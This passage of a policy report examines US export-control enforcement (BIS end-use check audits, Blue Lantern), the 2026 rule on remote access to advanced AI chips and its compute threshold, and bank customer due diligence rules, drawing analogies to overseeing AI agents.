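Some months later BIS may choose the machine for a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes the procedure. A specialist uses shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick the shipment, then notifies the company, its government or both. An export control officer visits, looks for the machine, checks that the workshop uses it as declared, and recommends a rating. The specialist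 records the result, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Advance notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, but the buyer still has to show the officer the machine.

At the end of 2024, BIS had 11 such officers in nine countries, including the United Arab Emirates, and an analyst in Canada. Elsewhere it relied on pairs of agents who flew in from the United States. A pair completed 25 to 30 checks in a week, but agents visited any one country only every two to three years. The Senate staff compared this coverage with the four chip makers' exports to Armenia and Georgia, two countries known for forwarding goods to Russia. Those exports nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS made five Russia-related checks in Armenia and none in Georgia.

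The officer's visit leads to one of three ratings. The last column gives the results for checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that BIS recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus.

| Rating | Meaning | Follow-up | Russia and Belarus checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer uses the item in line with the licence and the regulations | None | 544 |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of unauthorised use, diversion or another violation | BIS adds the buyer to an internal watch list and opens an investigative lead | 38, of which 7 had no lead |
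| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or could not be found | BIS adds the buyer to the watch list and may nominate it to the Unverified List | 94, of which 8 led to the Unverified List |

BIS staff examine later licence applications more closely if they involve anyone on the watch list. They cannot study every application in detail, so for most buyers this closer scrutiny is the most likely consequence of a bad visit. After an unfavourable check, agents also visit the American exporter to find out what it knew. Officials told the Senate staff that if the exporter broke the rules unwittingly, they try to "knowledge them up", so that the company would find it harder to plead ignorance the next time.

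Once a buyer is on the Unverified List, exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it. Before shipping it goods that need no licence, they must obtain another signed statement, in which the buyer agrees to cooperate with end-use checks. The Entity List is more restrictive. A listed company generally cannot receive American goods, often including ordinary ones, without a licence. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who goes on the list.

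How harsh the Entity List is in practice depends on how freely the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants those licences. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 of them, mostly for the Chinese companies SMIC and Huawei, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The bureau's current leadership chose to compare a whole presidential term with nine months, but the difference in length is far too small to explain the gap.

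### The two audits of 2026

The May audit covers 676 checks, made mostly to find goods that might reach Russia or Belarus through other countries. The Senate staff, using BIS figures, had counted 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in the same two years. The counts may differ because the auditors included only checks that BIS's case system labels as primarily about Russia or Belarus.

BIS can reasonably argue that a few well-targeted visits are better than many random ones, but the auditors found little evidence of careful targeting. They interviewed all eight specialists who selected the checks, and most did not know or did not use BIS's targeting guidelines. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None had carried out a risk assessment. The specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, using spreadsheets,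 and kept no record of the analysis behind their choices.

The auditors then examined 157 checks, including every unfavourable and unverified one. In 111 of them the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit, and for seven the specialists could find no documents. BIS also expects specialists to put a buyer on the watch list within days, but they did so promptly for only 26 of the 94 unverified checks. They were more than a year late in 23 cases and never added the buyer in another 15. One company had ignored BIS's request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

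An audit in 2020 had already found that end-use checks were selected inconsistently and that some were left open for years. BIS responded with guides that covered only how to enter data.

In its reply of March 2026, BIS accepted four of the six recommendations. It rejected a proposal to determine how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to hurry. It also pointed out that it had only 11 officers during the period, and it presented the fact that almost 20% of the checks were not favourable as proof that the checks worked. The percentage is correct, but officers could not complete 94 of those 132 checks. A high rate of such results also does not show that BIS chose the right shipments to check. To judge that, BIS would need to know how often a random sample of controlled shipments would have failed, and the auditors found that it has no real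 way to measure what its checks contribute to compliance.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) examined post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. BIS had approved 642 of these checks between fiscal 2020 and 2024, a period with 9,349,553 exports. Ninety-nine were still open in the case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of the open checks, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 had passed BIS's deadlines for closing a check, half of them by more than a year. As a result, specialists had failed to open five investigative leads or add the Chinese parties from 13 checks to the watch list. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders.

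There was about one approved verification for every 14,600 exports, or one for every 15,100 excluding the 23 that were never carried out. That is about 0.007% of exports, which is consistent with the auditors' description of "less than 1 percent" but far lower than it suggests.

This ratio still understates how closely BIS watches risky goods. The total covers all exports, including goods that need no licence, such as farm products, and items that other agencies control. BIS raised this objection to a similar comparison in the May audit. Although specialists choose the checks unevenly, the checks also concentrate on sensitive items and doubtful buyers. A fairer ratio would count only controlled shipments, but the June audit does not include that number.

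The rate of checks depends heavily on the denominator. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, its latest global count, up from 1,509 in 2023. That is about one check for every 17 of the year's 30,500 licence applications. This ratio overstates BIS's coverage, because one licence can cover many shipments and some checks concern goods that needed no licence. The true rate for controlled goods probably lies somewhere between the two figures, and either way BIS leaves most shipments unchecked.

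BIS agreed with both recommendations in the June audit and promised regular reports on the status of each check. It disputed the finding that it had "not taken adequate action", arguing that the auditors had examined only one part of its enforcement, and it blamed weaknesses on the previous administration. The auditors replied that end-use checks are BIS's primary means of confirming that goods are where they should be. Both points are fair. Investigations and fines can punish diversion discovered in other ways, but a licence condition on how a buyer uses a machine has little effect if nobody checks whether the buyer is complying.

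### The State Department's checks on arms

The State Department licenses weapons exports and runs its own programme of visits, called Blue Lantern. In fiscal 2025 it started checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries and closed more than 350 cases, of which 27% were unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The share was more than a third the year before, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

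Refusal to cooperate was the most common cause in fiscal 2025, with 55 cases. In another 20 cases, the officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the buyer existed. BIS would rate many of these checks unverified, so it is fairer to compare them with all BIS results that are not favourable. Those results made up about 20% of the Russia and Belarus checks and, as BIS told the Senate staff, about 25% of its checks on average.

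The two programmes therefore get bad or inconclusive results at similar rates. Both target exports that seem suspicious, so neither rate estimates how often exports overall are diverted. Blue Lantern also conducts too few checks to show trends by region. In South and Central Asia the unfavourable share rose from about 17% to 50% in one year, while in Europe it fell from 41% to 22%.

### What the paperwork achieves without a visit

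An inspector will probably never see the Ohio manufacturer's machine, but the signed statement still has legal effects. If the workshop had signed nothing and the machine turned up in a Russian factory, prosecutors would have to establish what each company had intended. Making a false statement to obtain a licence, or in an export filing, is an offence whatever happens to the goods. In October 2024 a man received six months' home confinement, two years' probation and a $4,000 fine for submitting false export documents for a stolen-vehicle smuggling operation. Declarations about AI agents would need a similar law to have the same effect.

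The exporter also has a good reason to insist on a statement, because it can rely on one as long as there are no red flags. If the exporter has serious doubts and files the statement anyway, it becomes liable itself. The arrangement works less well when the exporter wants the sale and the buyer's story is just plausible enough, because both can then use the signed statement to deflect blame.

American courts have little power over a workshop in Dubai, but BIS can restrict its supplies. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would start the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after a further 60 days. The policy mattered most in China, where the government has to agree to visits. Verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023. The threat of listing probably contributed,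 but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions in those months, and BIS was looking harder for goods bound for Russia through Hong Kong.

The threat depends on BIS carrying it out, which the May audit gives reason to doubt. It works on a buyer that expects to order again, such as a workshop that will need spare parts and software updates, but a company set up for a single purchase has little to lose, because its owners can register another under a new name. Russia relied heavily on intermediaries in third countries, and by the end of 2023 its imports of battlefield goods had largely returned to pre-war levels, according to research by the KSE Institute in Kyiv cited by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's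 servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia.

Penalties have grown since the Senate staff criticised the scarcity of enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in calendar 2025, up from $16 million the year before, and a further $252 million from the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials in February 2026. Its investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, but these include drug and firearms cases and are weak evidence of how often a false end-user statement leads to punishment. The largest fines fell on American companies, which have assets the government can reach and licences they need to keep.

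## The 2026 US rule on remote access to advanced chips

Export licensing normally applies only when goods change hands, which left a serious gap for advanced AI chips. From October 2022 BIS progressively restricted sales of the best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent time on the same chips in another country's data centres. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on this remote access, under which it expects chip sellers to find out about their customers' customers. A model developer would have to do the same to learn who uses an agent built on its model.

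### How the gap arose

BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

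As the restrictions on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. An article in the National Law Review (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that served Chinese customers, and partly to probable smuggling. An October 2023 rule had required a licence to ship advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not expressly mention rental. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have established worldwide licensing for advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the 2026 rule formally repeals it.

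BIS (2026) says in its press release that the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. An agency rarely disclaims authorship of its own regulation, and WilmerHale takes the remark as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

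### What section 744.24 requires

The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" of computing power. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. As the National Law Review article points out, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them.

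Suppose a server maker in Texas sells 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a data centre in Finland. The data centre rents 800 of them to a start-up in Singapore, which uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The server maker needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement, even though no Chinese company has bought or rented a chip. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS's introduction to the rule extends it to unrestricted customers that train models for a restricted company, provide models to one or take part in such training.

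Providing models is the broadest of these categories. It would seem to cover a start-up that trained a model for its own purposes and later sold access to it in Shanghai. The rule could therefore affect some businesses that sell AI services to Chinese customers and run them on rented chips outside the United States. It is less clear how much of the start-up's computing power would count towards the threshold if only a tenth of its work were for Shanghai. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) urges companies to comment on how BIS adds up computing power. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

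Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among linked data centres, because BIS adds together the access that restricted companies receive across them. Separate sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they work as one, even if the link is only digital.

The rule also applies after delivery. If the Finnish data centre had only European customers when the chips arrived and took on the Singapore start-up a year later, the change of use would need a licence. BIS treats such a change as an in-country transfer, an existing category in export law, even though the chips do not move. Whoever has the chips at the time must get the licence, including an operator that bought them second-hand. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

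Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The threat is still credible, because data centres have to replace their chips every few years and BIS can cut off the supply.

Computing power used exclusively for a commercial recommender system is exempt. These systems rank or suggest products and content, as on online shops and social networks. The exemption does not cover systems that also generate text, images or software. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it receives and what checks the supplier made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule contradicts itself, because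 its introduction gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, while the binding text exempts them. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before they rely on it.

BIS will review licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, whereas most direct sales to Chinese companies face a presumption of denial. Renting chips therefore remains easier than buying them, at least formally. A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS considers diversion from those countries unusually likely. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports each month's shipments. Governments that tolerate evasion may also face consequences, including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing,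 according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

### Checking a customer's customers

The rule leaves private companies to discover the Shanghai client. To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, an exporter "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide" information about the data centre's checks on its customers. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. If the data centre can't or won't supply the information, that is a red flag, and the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

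The rule is stricter than BIS's general guidance, which lets an exporter rely on what its customer says until something looks wrong. Under the rule, the exporter has to ask, and a customer's failure to answer counts against the sale. Commercial pressure then passes the duty down the supply chain. A Finnish data centre that keeps no records of its customers will struggle to buy American chips, so it has to question its own customers even if no official ever contacts it.

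In the example, however, the required ownership check would miss the Chinese connection. The start-up's owners are all Singaporean, and the data centre's records would accurately show that. The connection comes from the start-up's work, and the data centre would learn of it only by asking who the model was for. Greenberg Traurig reads the rule as requiring data centres to identify end uses and access arrangements as well as owners. Katten recommends that data centres obtain statements about intended uses, including model training. It also recommends contracts that ban resale and use by restricted companies, with rights to audit, suspend and terminate.

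Each company in this chain relies on the next to be honest. The server maker has no contract with the start-up and mostly checks whether the data centre has a working procedure. The Ohio machine-tool maker in the earlier example was better placed because the Dubai workshop itself signed an end-user statement. If the start-up lied to the data centre, the server maker's file might be complete but contain a false answer. The file would still help the server maker show that it had no knowledge, and investigators could check the start-up's written statement.

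The seller also has duties later on. Katten says that anyone who ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's authorisation. Legal 500 goes further and describes a continuing duty to monitor. A seller that learned of the Shanghai project after delivery might have to notify the parties or seek authorisation. Under the rule, sellers have nothing like a bank's daily view of its customers' transactions, so the seller would probably learn of the change only from the data centre, a whistleblower or the press.

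### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. It works half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips.

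The National Law Review article calculates how much hardware would exceed the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold is low by the standards of earlier policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much. It is also low compared with what frontier training requires. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a rough calculation shows how long 758 H100s would take to perform that many:

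- Divided by 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.
- Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second.
- It would need about 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds to reach 10²⁶ operations, or about ten and a half years.

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve that time. To finish in 100 days with 16-bit numbers, a company would need about 29,000 H100s, nearly 40 times the threshold. With so wide a margin, a Chinese developer could not come close to a frontier training run by renting just under the limit from a few operators. The rule also covers the training of much smaller models. The drawback is that many data centres with no part in frontier training must now examine their customers' ownership.

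A compute threshold suits training because a large training run needs thousands of chips that work closely together. Running an agent takes far less computing power. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token, or word fragment, it processes. If the 40-person network-testing firm uses a model with 100 billion active parameters and one overnight run takes 10 million tokens, the run needs 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. In principle, 758 H100s could perform these in about seven seconds. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency the run would take little more than a minute.

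The firm could run a moderately large open-weight model on a single server with eight H100s, which is about 1% of the threshold. If it rented its model from a developer, it would rent no chips. A threshold low enough to cover that server would also cover a great many university laboratories and ordinary businesses.

Agents are also easy to spread across operators. Someone who rented 700 H100s from each of 40 unconnected operators would be under the limit at every one. Training a single model that way would be difficult, and connecting the sites might turn them into linked data centres. Copies of an agent don't need to be connected, so the same person could run tens of thousands of them.

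Even above the limit, the amount of computing power a customer uses is a poor guide to its purpose. BIS needed an exception for recommender systems because they can use as much computing power as a project BIS wants to stop, and a supplier can use the exception only if it knows what the customer is doing. A compute threshold might help find someone running a very large number of copies of an agent at one site, but it would not show what the copies were doing.

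### The dispute over legal authority

BIS based the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and cited the same Act as its reason for skipping the usual notice and public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports the whole rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' cloud access to chips and other technology. The bill has had some support from both parties but has not become law. A company challenging the rule could argue that BIS would not have asked for a power it already had.

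The objection is stronger against some parts of the rule than others. When the Texas server maker ships chips to Finland, it is plainly exporting goods, and BIS has long attached conditions to exports based on how the buyer will use them. The 2009 opinion concerned the rental service and need not conflict with such a condition. BIS has a weaker case when chips already in Finland stay there and the operator merely accepts a new customer. The rule then comes close to licensing the service itself, which BIS had said it did not regulate. The lobbying is suggestive but not conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have.

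A related objection is that part of the rule is retroactive. In the rule's introduction, BIS reinterprets the October 2023 control on chips shipped "for an entity" in China or Macau. In the passage that Holland & Knight quote, BIS claims that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments to the restricted companies themselves. On this reading, the control also applied if a restricted company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the control under this reading to report themselves.

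The difference matters for small data centres. A seller that shipped 200 H100s to Malaysia in 2024, knowing that a Chinese company would rent 120 of them, would have been far below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading it still needed a licence. The National Law Review article objects that many companies had thought such rentals were lawful, as BIS's own enforcement suggested, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments "contestable". BIS can reply that "for" is broader than "to", and that a chip bought to serve one Chinese tenant is bought for that tenant. But a company that had read the 2009 opinion and watched BIS leave the rental trade alone for three years had good reason to think the rentals were lawful. Such a company now has to decide whether to report conduct that may have been legal, and Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer first.

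### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that was a major buyer of Nvidia chips, shows how an intermediary can become a concern long after it becomes a customer. Johnson cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion in deals between the two companies, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Most of what follows comes from *New York Times* reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

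Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In October 2026 the *Times* reported US intelligence officials had concluded that the executive, who had since left Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

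The new rule might have changed some of this. Nvidia, or the server maker that supplied Megaspeed, would have had to obtain Megaspeed's records of its customer checks, and Megaspeed would have put its next shipment at risk by refusing. But the records would have come from the company under suspicion, and they could not have shown whether chips had left the building. The new licence requirement for Singapore and its neighbours addresses smuggling more directly, because BIS can examine a sale before the chips leave the United States. The case also shows that the rule relies on sellers to question some of their best customers.

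### The defence authorisation bill

Congress may soon give controls on remote access a firmer legal basis. In July, Republican Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the act needed agreed to put it in the final package. The act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them, but Eastland describes a ban on sales lasting at least 18 months.

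Congress had not passed the package by early December, though it has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century. If the remote-access provisions survive, they should weaken the argument that BIS lacks authority over future rentals, but they would not necessarily settle whether rentals from 2023 to 2026 were lawful.

The same package is due to include the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Nvidia had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software. Such a tool could have helped investigators check whether Megaspeed's chips were still in its data centres. It would not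 reveal the Shanghai company in the Finnish example, because those chips never leave Finland.

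## How banks identify and assess their customers

A bank handles every payment through a customer's account, whereas a chip seller rarely learns what happens in a data centre after delivery. Anti-money-laundering law uses this access by requiring the bank to establish who the customer is, form a view of what the account is for, and check whether the payments fit that purpose. The duty is much weaker when the customer is itself a financial institution with its own customers.

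### The international standard and the American rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the international standard. Its recommendations are not binding law, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, and FATF publicly names those with serious weaknesses. Recommendation 10 forbids anonymous accounts and requires customer due diligence in four situations:

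- the bank takes on a new customer;
- someone who is not a regular customer makes a transaction above $15,000, or certain wire transfers;
- the bank suspects money laundering or terrorist financing;
- the bank doubts the identification data it already holds.

A bank that cannot complete the checks should refuse the account or end the relationship, and consider reporting the customer.

In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes most of the corresponding rules, some jointly with the banking regulators. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification Program Requirements* explains that the customer identification programme comes under section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The customer due diligence rule followed in 2016, and banks had until May 2018 to comply. Together the two cover the same four elements as Recommendation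 10.

| Element | FATF Recommendation 10 | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources | Collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for a person, a date of birth, then verify the identity |
| Beneficial owners | Identify them and take reasonable measures to verify who they are | Identify everyone who owns 25% or more of a company, plus one person who controls it |
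| Nature and purpose | Understand the purpose of the relationship | Understand it well enough to build a risk profile |
| Continuing monitoring | Check that transactions fit what the bank knows about the customer | Look for suspicious transactions and update the customer's details as the risk requires |

Under the identification rule, published in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must form "a reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. It can examine documents, such as a passport or a company's articles of incorporation. It can also compare the customer's details with a credit bureau's records, contact the customer, or check references with other banks. The bank must collect the customer's details before opening the account but may verify them within a reasonable time afterwards. Its written procedures must cover what the customer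 may do with the account in the meantime and when the bank will close it if verification fails. The bank must also check whether the customer appears on the government's designated lists of known or suspected terrorists.

### Who counts as a beneficial owner

Articles of incorporation prove that a company exists, but often don't show who profits from it. The due diligence rule therefore requires banks to ask about a company's beneficial owners. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) defines these as every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners.

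A person's indirect stake is calculated by multiplying the percentages along each chain of ownership and adding the results. In FinCEN's example, two holding companies each own half of the customer. Betty owns 40% of the first and a third of the second, so her stake in the customer is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 33⅓%, or 36⅔%, and the bank must identify her. Carl and Diane each own a third of the second company and nothing else. Each therefore has a 16⅔% stake in the customer, and the bank need not identify them.

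The ownership threshold is simple to apply, but companies can easily avoid it. If five people own 20% each, the bank has to identify only the person who runs the company. Banks may set a lower threshold for a risky customer, but FinCEN points out that closer monitoring might help more.

A more serious weakness is that the company names its own owners. A bank must verify the identities of the people named, but it may accept the company's word that they are the owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the claim. A criminal can therefore persuade a cousin to pose as the owner and submit the cousin's genuine driving licence. FinCEN says that companies must not name such stand-ins, but the bank has no general duty to investigate the ownership structure.

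Some customers are exempt from the ownership requirement because regulators or the public can already find out about them. These customers include regulated American banks, companies listed on the main US stock exchanges, and government bodies. A non-profit organisation has no owners in the relevant sense, so the bank identifies only someone who controls it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Congress tried to give investigators a separate source of ownership information through the Corporate Transparency Act, enacted in 2021, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. Congress also intended banks to be able to consult the database with the customer's consent. After a series of conflicting court orders, the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting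 Requirements* (2026) announced the final version of that exemption on 11 August. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report, but only their foreign owners. FinCEN will also delete the information it collected about Americans.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026, arguing that the Treasury has in effect repealed the Act without Congress. By their figures, reported in Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026), the number of companies that must report fell from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000. They also argue that a foreign company could avoid the remaining reporting duty by setting up an American subsidiary. FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*, and the states have asked the court to stop it. Sidley's *State Attorneys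 General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that the exemption remains in force during the case.

Banks must still ask companies who owns them, because the due diligence rule requires it. But they can no longer expect to compare the answer with a report the company filed with the government. That comparison would have been limited because FinCEN did not independently verify the reports, but an owner who lied to the bank would also have had to lie to the government to keep the two answers consistent.

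The bank's own duty has also become lighter. Until February 2026, a bank had to identify a company's owners each time the company opened an account. FinCEN now requires this only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, reports that FinCEN considers the change unlikely to undermine risk-based checks. That is probably right for a company whose owners stay the same. But banks have no duty to refresh ownership information at routine reviews, so a criminal who buys a company with an existing account may go unnoticed until its payments change.

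In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make this relief permanent. According to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), the proposal would also let banks obtain ownership information from third parties if the customer certified it. To identify a beneficial owner, banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authorities issue to people without a Social Security number. A foreign owner could still give a passport number.

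The same proposal expressly allows banks to ask about a beneficial owner's immigration status and right to work if other risk factors warrant it. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) stresses that the proposal would not require banks to ask these questions. Crowell & Moring believes banks that do ask could face discrimination claims, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns that a future administration might examine their reasons for asking. Once banks have a legal duty to question their customers, a government can use that duty for purposes only loosely connected to money laundering. Comments on the proposal are due by 19 January 2027.

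In June, regulators jointly proposed extending the identification duty to companies that issue payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value (Federal Register, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, 2026).

### One company account at low and high risk

Suppose a dental equipment supplier in Columbus applies for a business account. Two sisters each own half, and one of them runs it. The bank collects the company's name, address and taxpayer number and looks at its Ohio registration. It takes both sisters' names, dates of birth, addresses and Social Security numbers, and it may accept photocopies of their driving licences. It also checks the names against government lists.

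The purpose of the account is almost obvious. The bank would expect payments from dentists, wages for a few staff and regular transfers to manufacturers, perhaps $80,000 a month in all. FinCEN allows a bank to decide that it need not ask a low-risk customer any further questions. FATF calls this simplified due diligence, and its examples include updating the file less often, monitoring less intensively, and inferring the account's purpose from its type. A bank may not use simplified measures when it suspects money laundering. An American bank must also identify the sisters even if it considers them low-risk.

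Suppose a holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns 70% of the same business, which plans to sell equipment to distributors in Central Asia. The business expects to receive $2 million a month in wire transfers, some of them from companies other than the buyers. The bank has to identify any individual whose indirect share reaches 25%. It would probably also ask why the business needs the holding company, where the original capital came from, and who the distributors are. It could request contracts and invoices, and record which countries and amounts it expects to see in the transfers. FATF's examples of enhanced due diligence also include getting senior management's approval, monitoring the account more closely, and requiring the first payment to come from the customer's account at another bank with similar standards.

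American law leaves much of this to the bank. FinCEN prescribes no risk categories, and a bank does not have to treat a customer as high-risk just because a government warning names its trade or country. The law requires specific enhanced checks for some foreign banks' accounts and for private banking accounts held by wealthy foreigners, but not for this dental supplier. Two banks could therefore reasonably ask the supplier different questions, provided each could explain its approach to an examiner.

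The answers form what the Federal Register's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) calls a baseline for judging later activity. If the sisters' account suddenly received $400,000 from a shell company in Cyprus and sent it to Hong Kong the next day, the bank would have grounds to ask questions, update its information and perhaps file a suspicious-activity report. The stated purpose is useful even if it is false, because a launderer who claims to sell dental equipment has to make the account look like a dental supplier's. This is harder than filling in a form, but it is easier for a business that normally handles large and irregular sums.

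National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* describes an April 2026 Treasury proposal for banks to direct more attention and resources to risky customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to "explicitly permit financial institutions to de-prioritize lower risks", as quoted in Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026). This approach makes sense if a bank can recognise its risky customers at the start. But the sisters' account would get less attention because of a judgement made before the Cyprus payment arrived.

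### When the customer is another bank

In correspondent banking, one bank makes payments for another bank's customers. A clothing importer in Nairobi may need to pay a supplier in Los Angeles in dollars. Its Kenyan bank has no American branch, so it holds an account at a bank in New York, which makes the payment. The importer is the New York bank's nested customer. The New York bank sees the names and the amount in the payment message, but the Kenyan bank keeps the importer's file in Nairobi.

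The due diligence rule does not impose a general duty on banks to collect information on the importer. FinCEN says the rule does not "categorically require" a bank to gather information from another financial institution about that institution's customers. FATF took the same position in its 2016 guidance on correspondent banking. If New York banks had to open a file on every customer of every foreign bank they served, they would duplicate a great deal of work and probably close many accounts.

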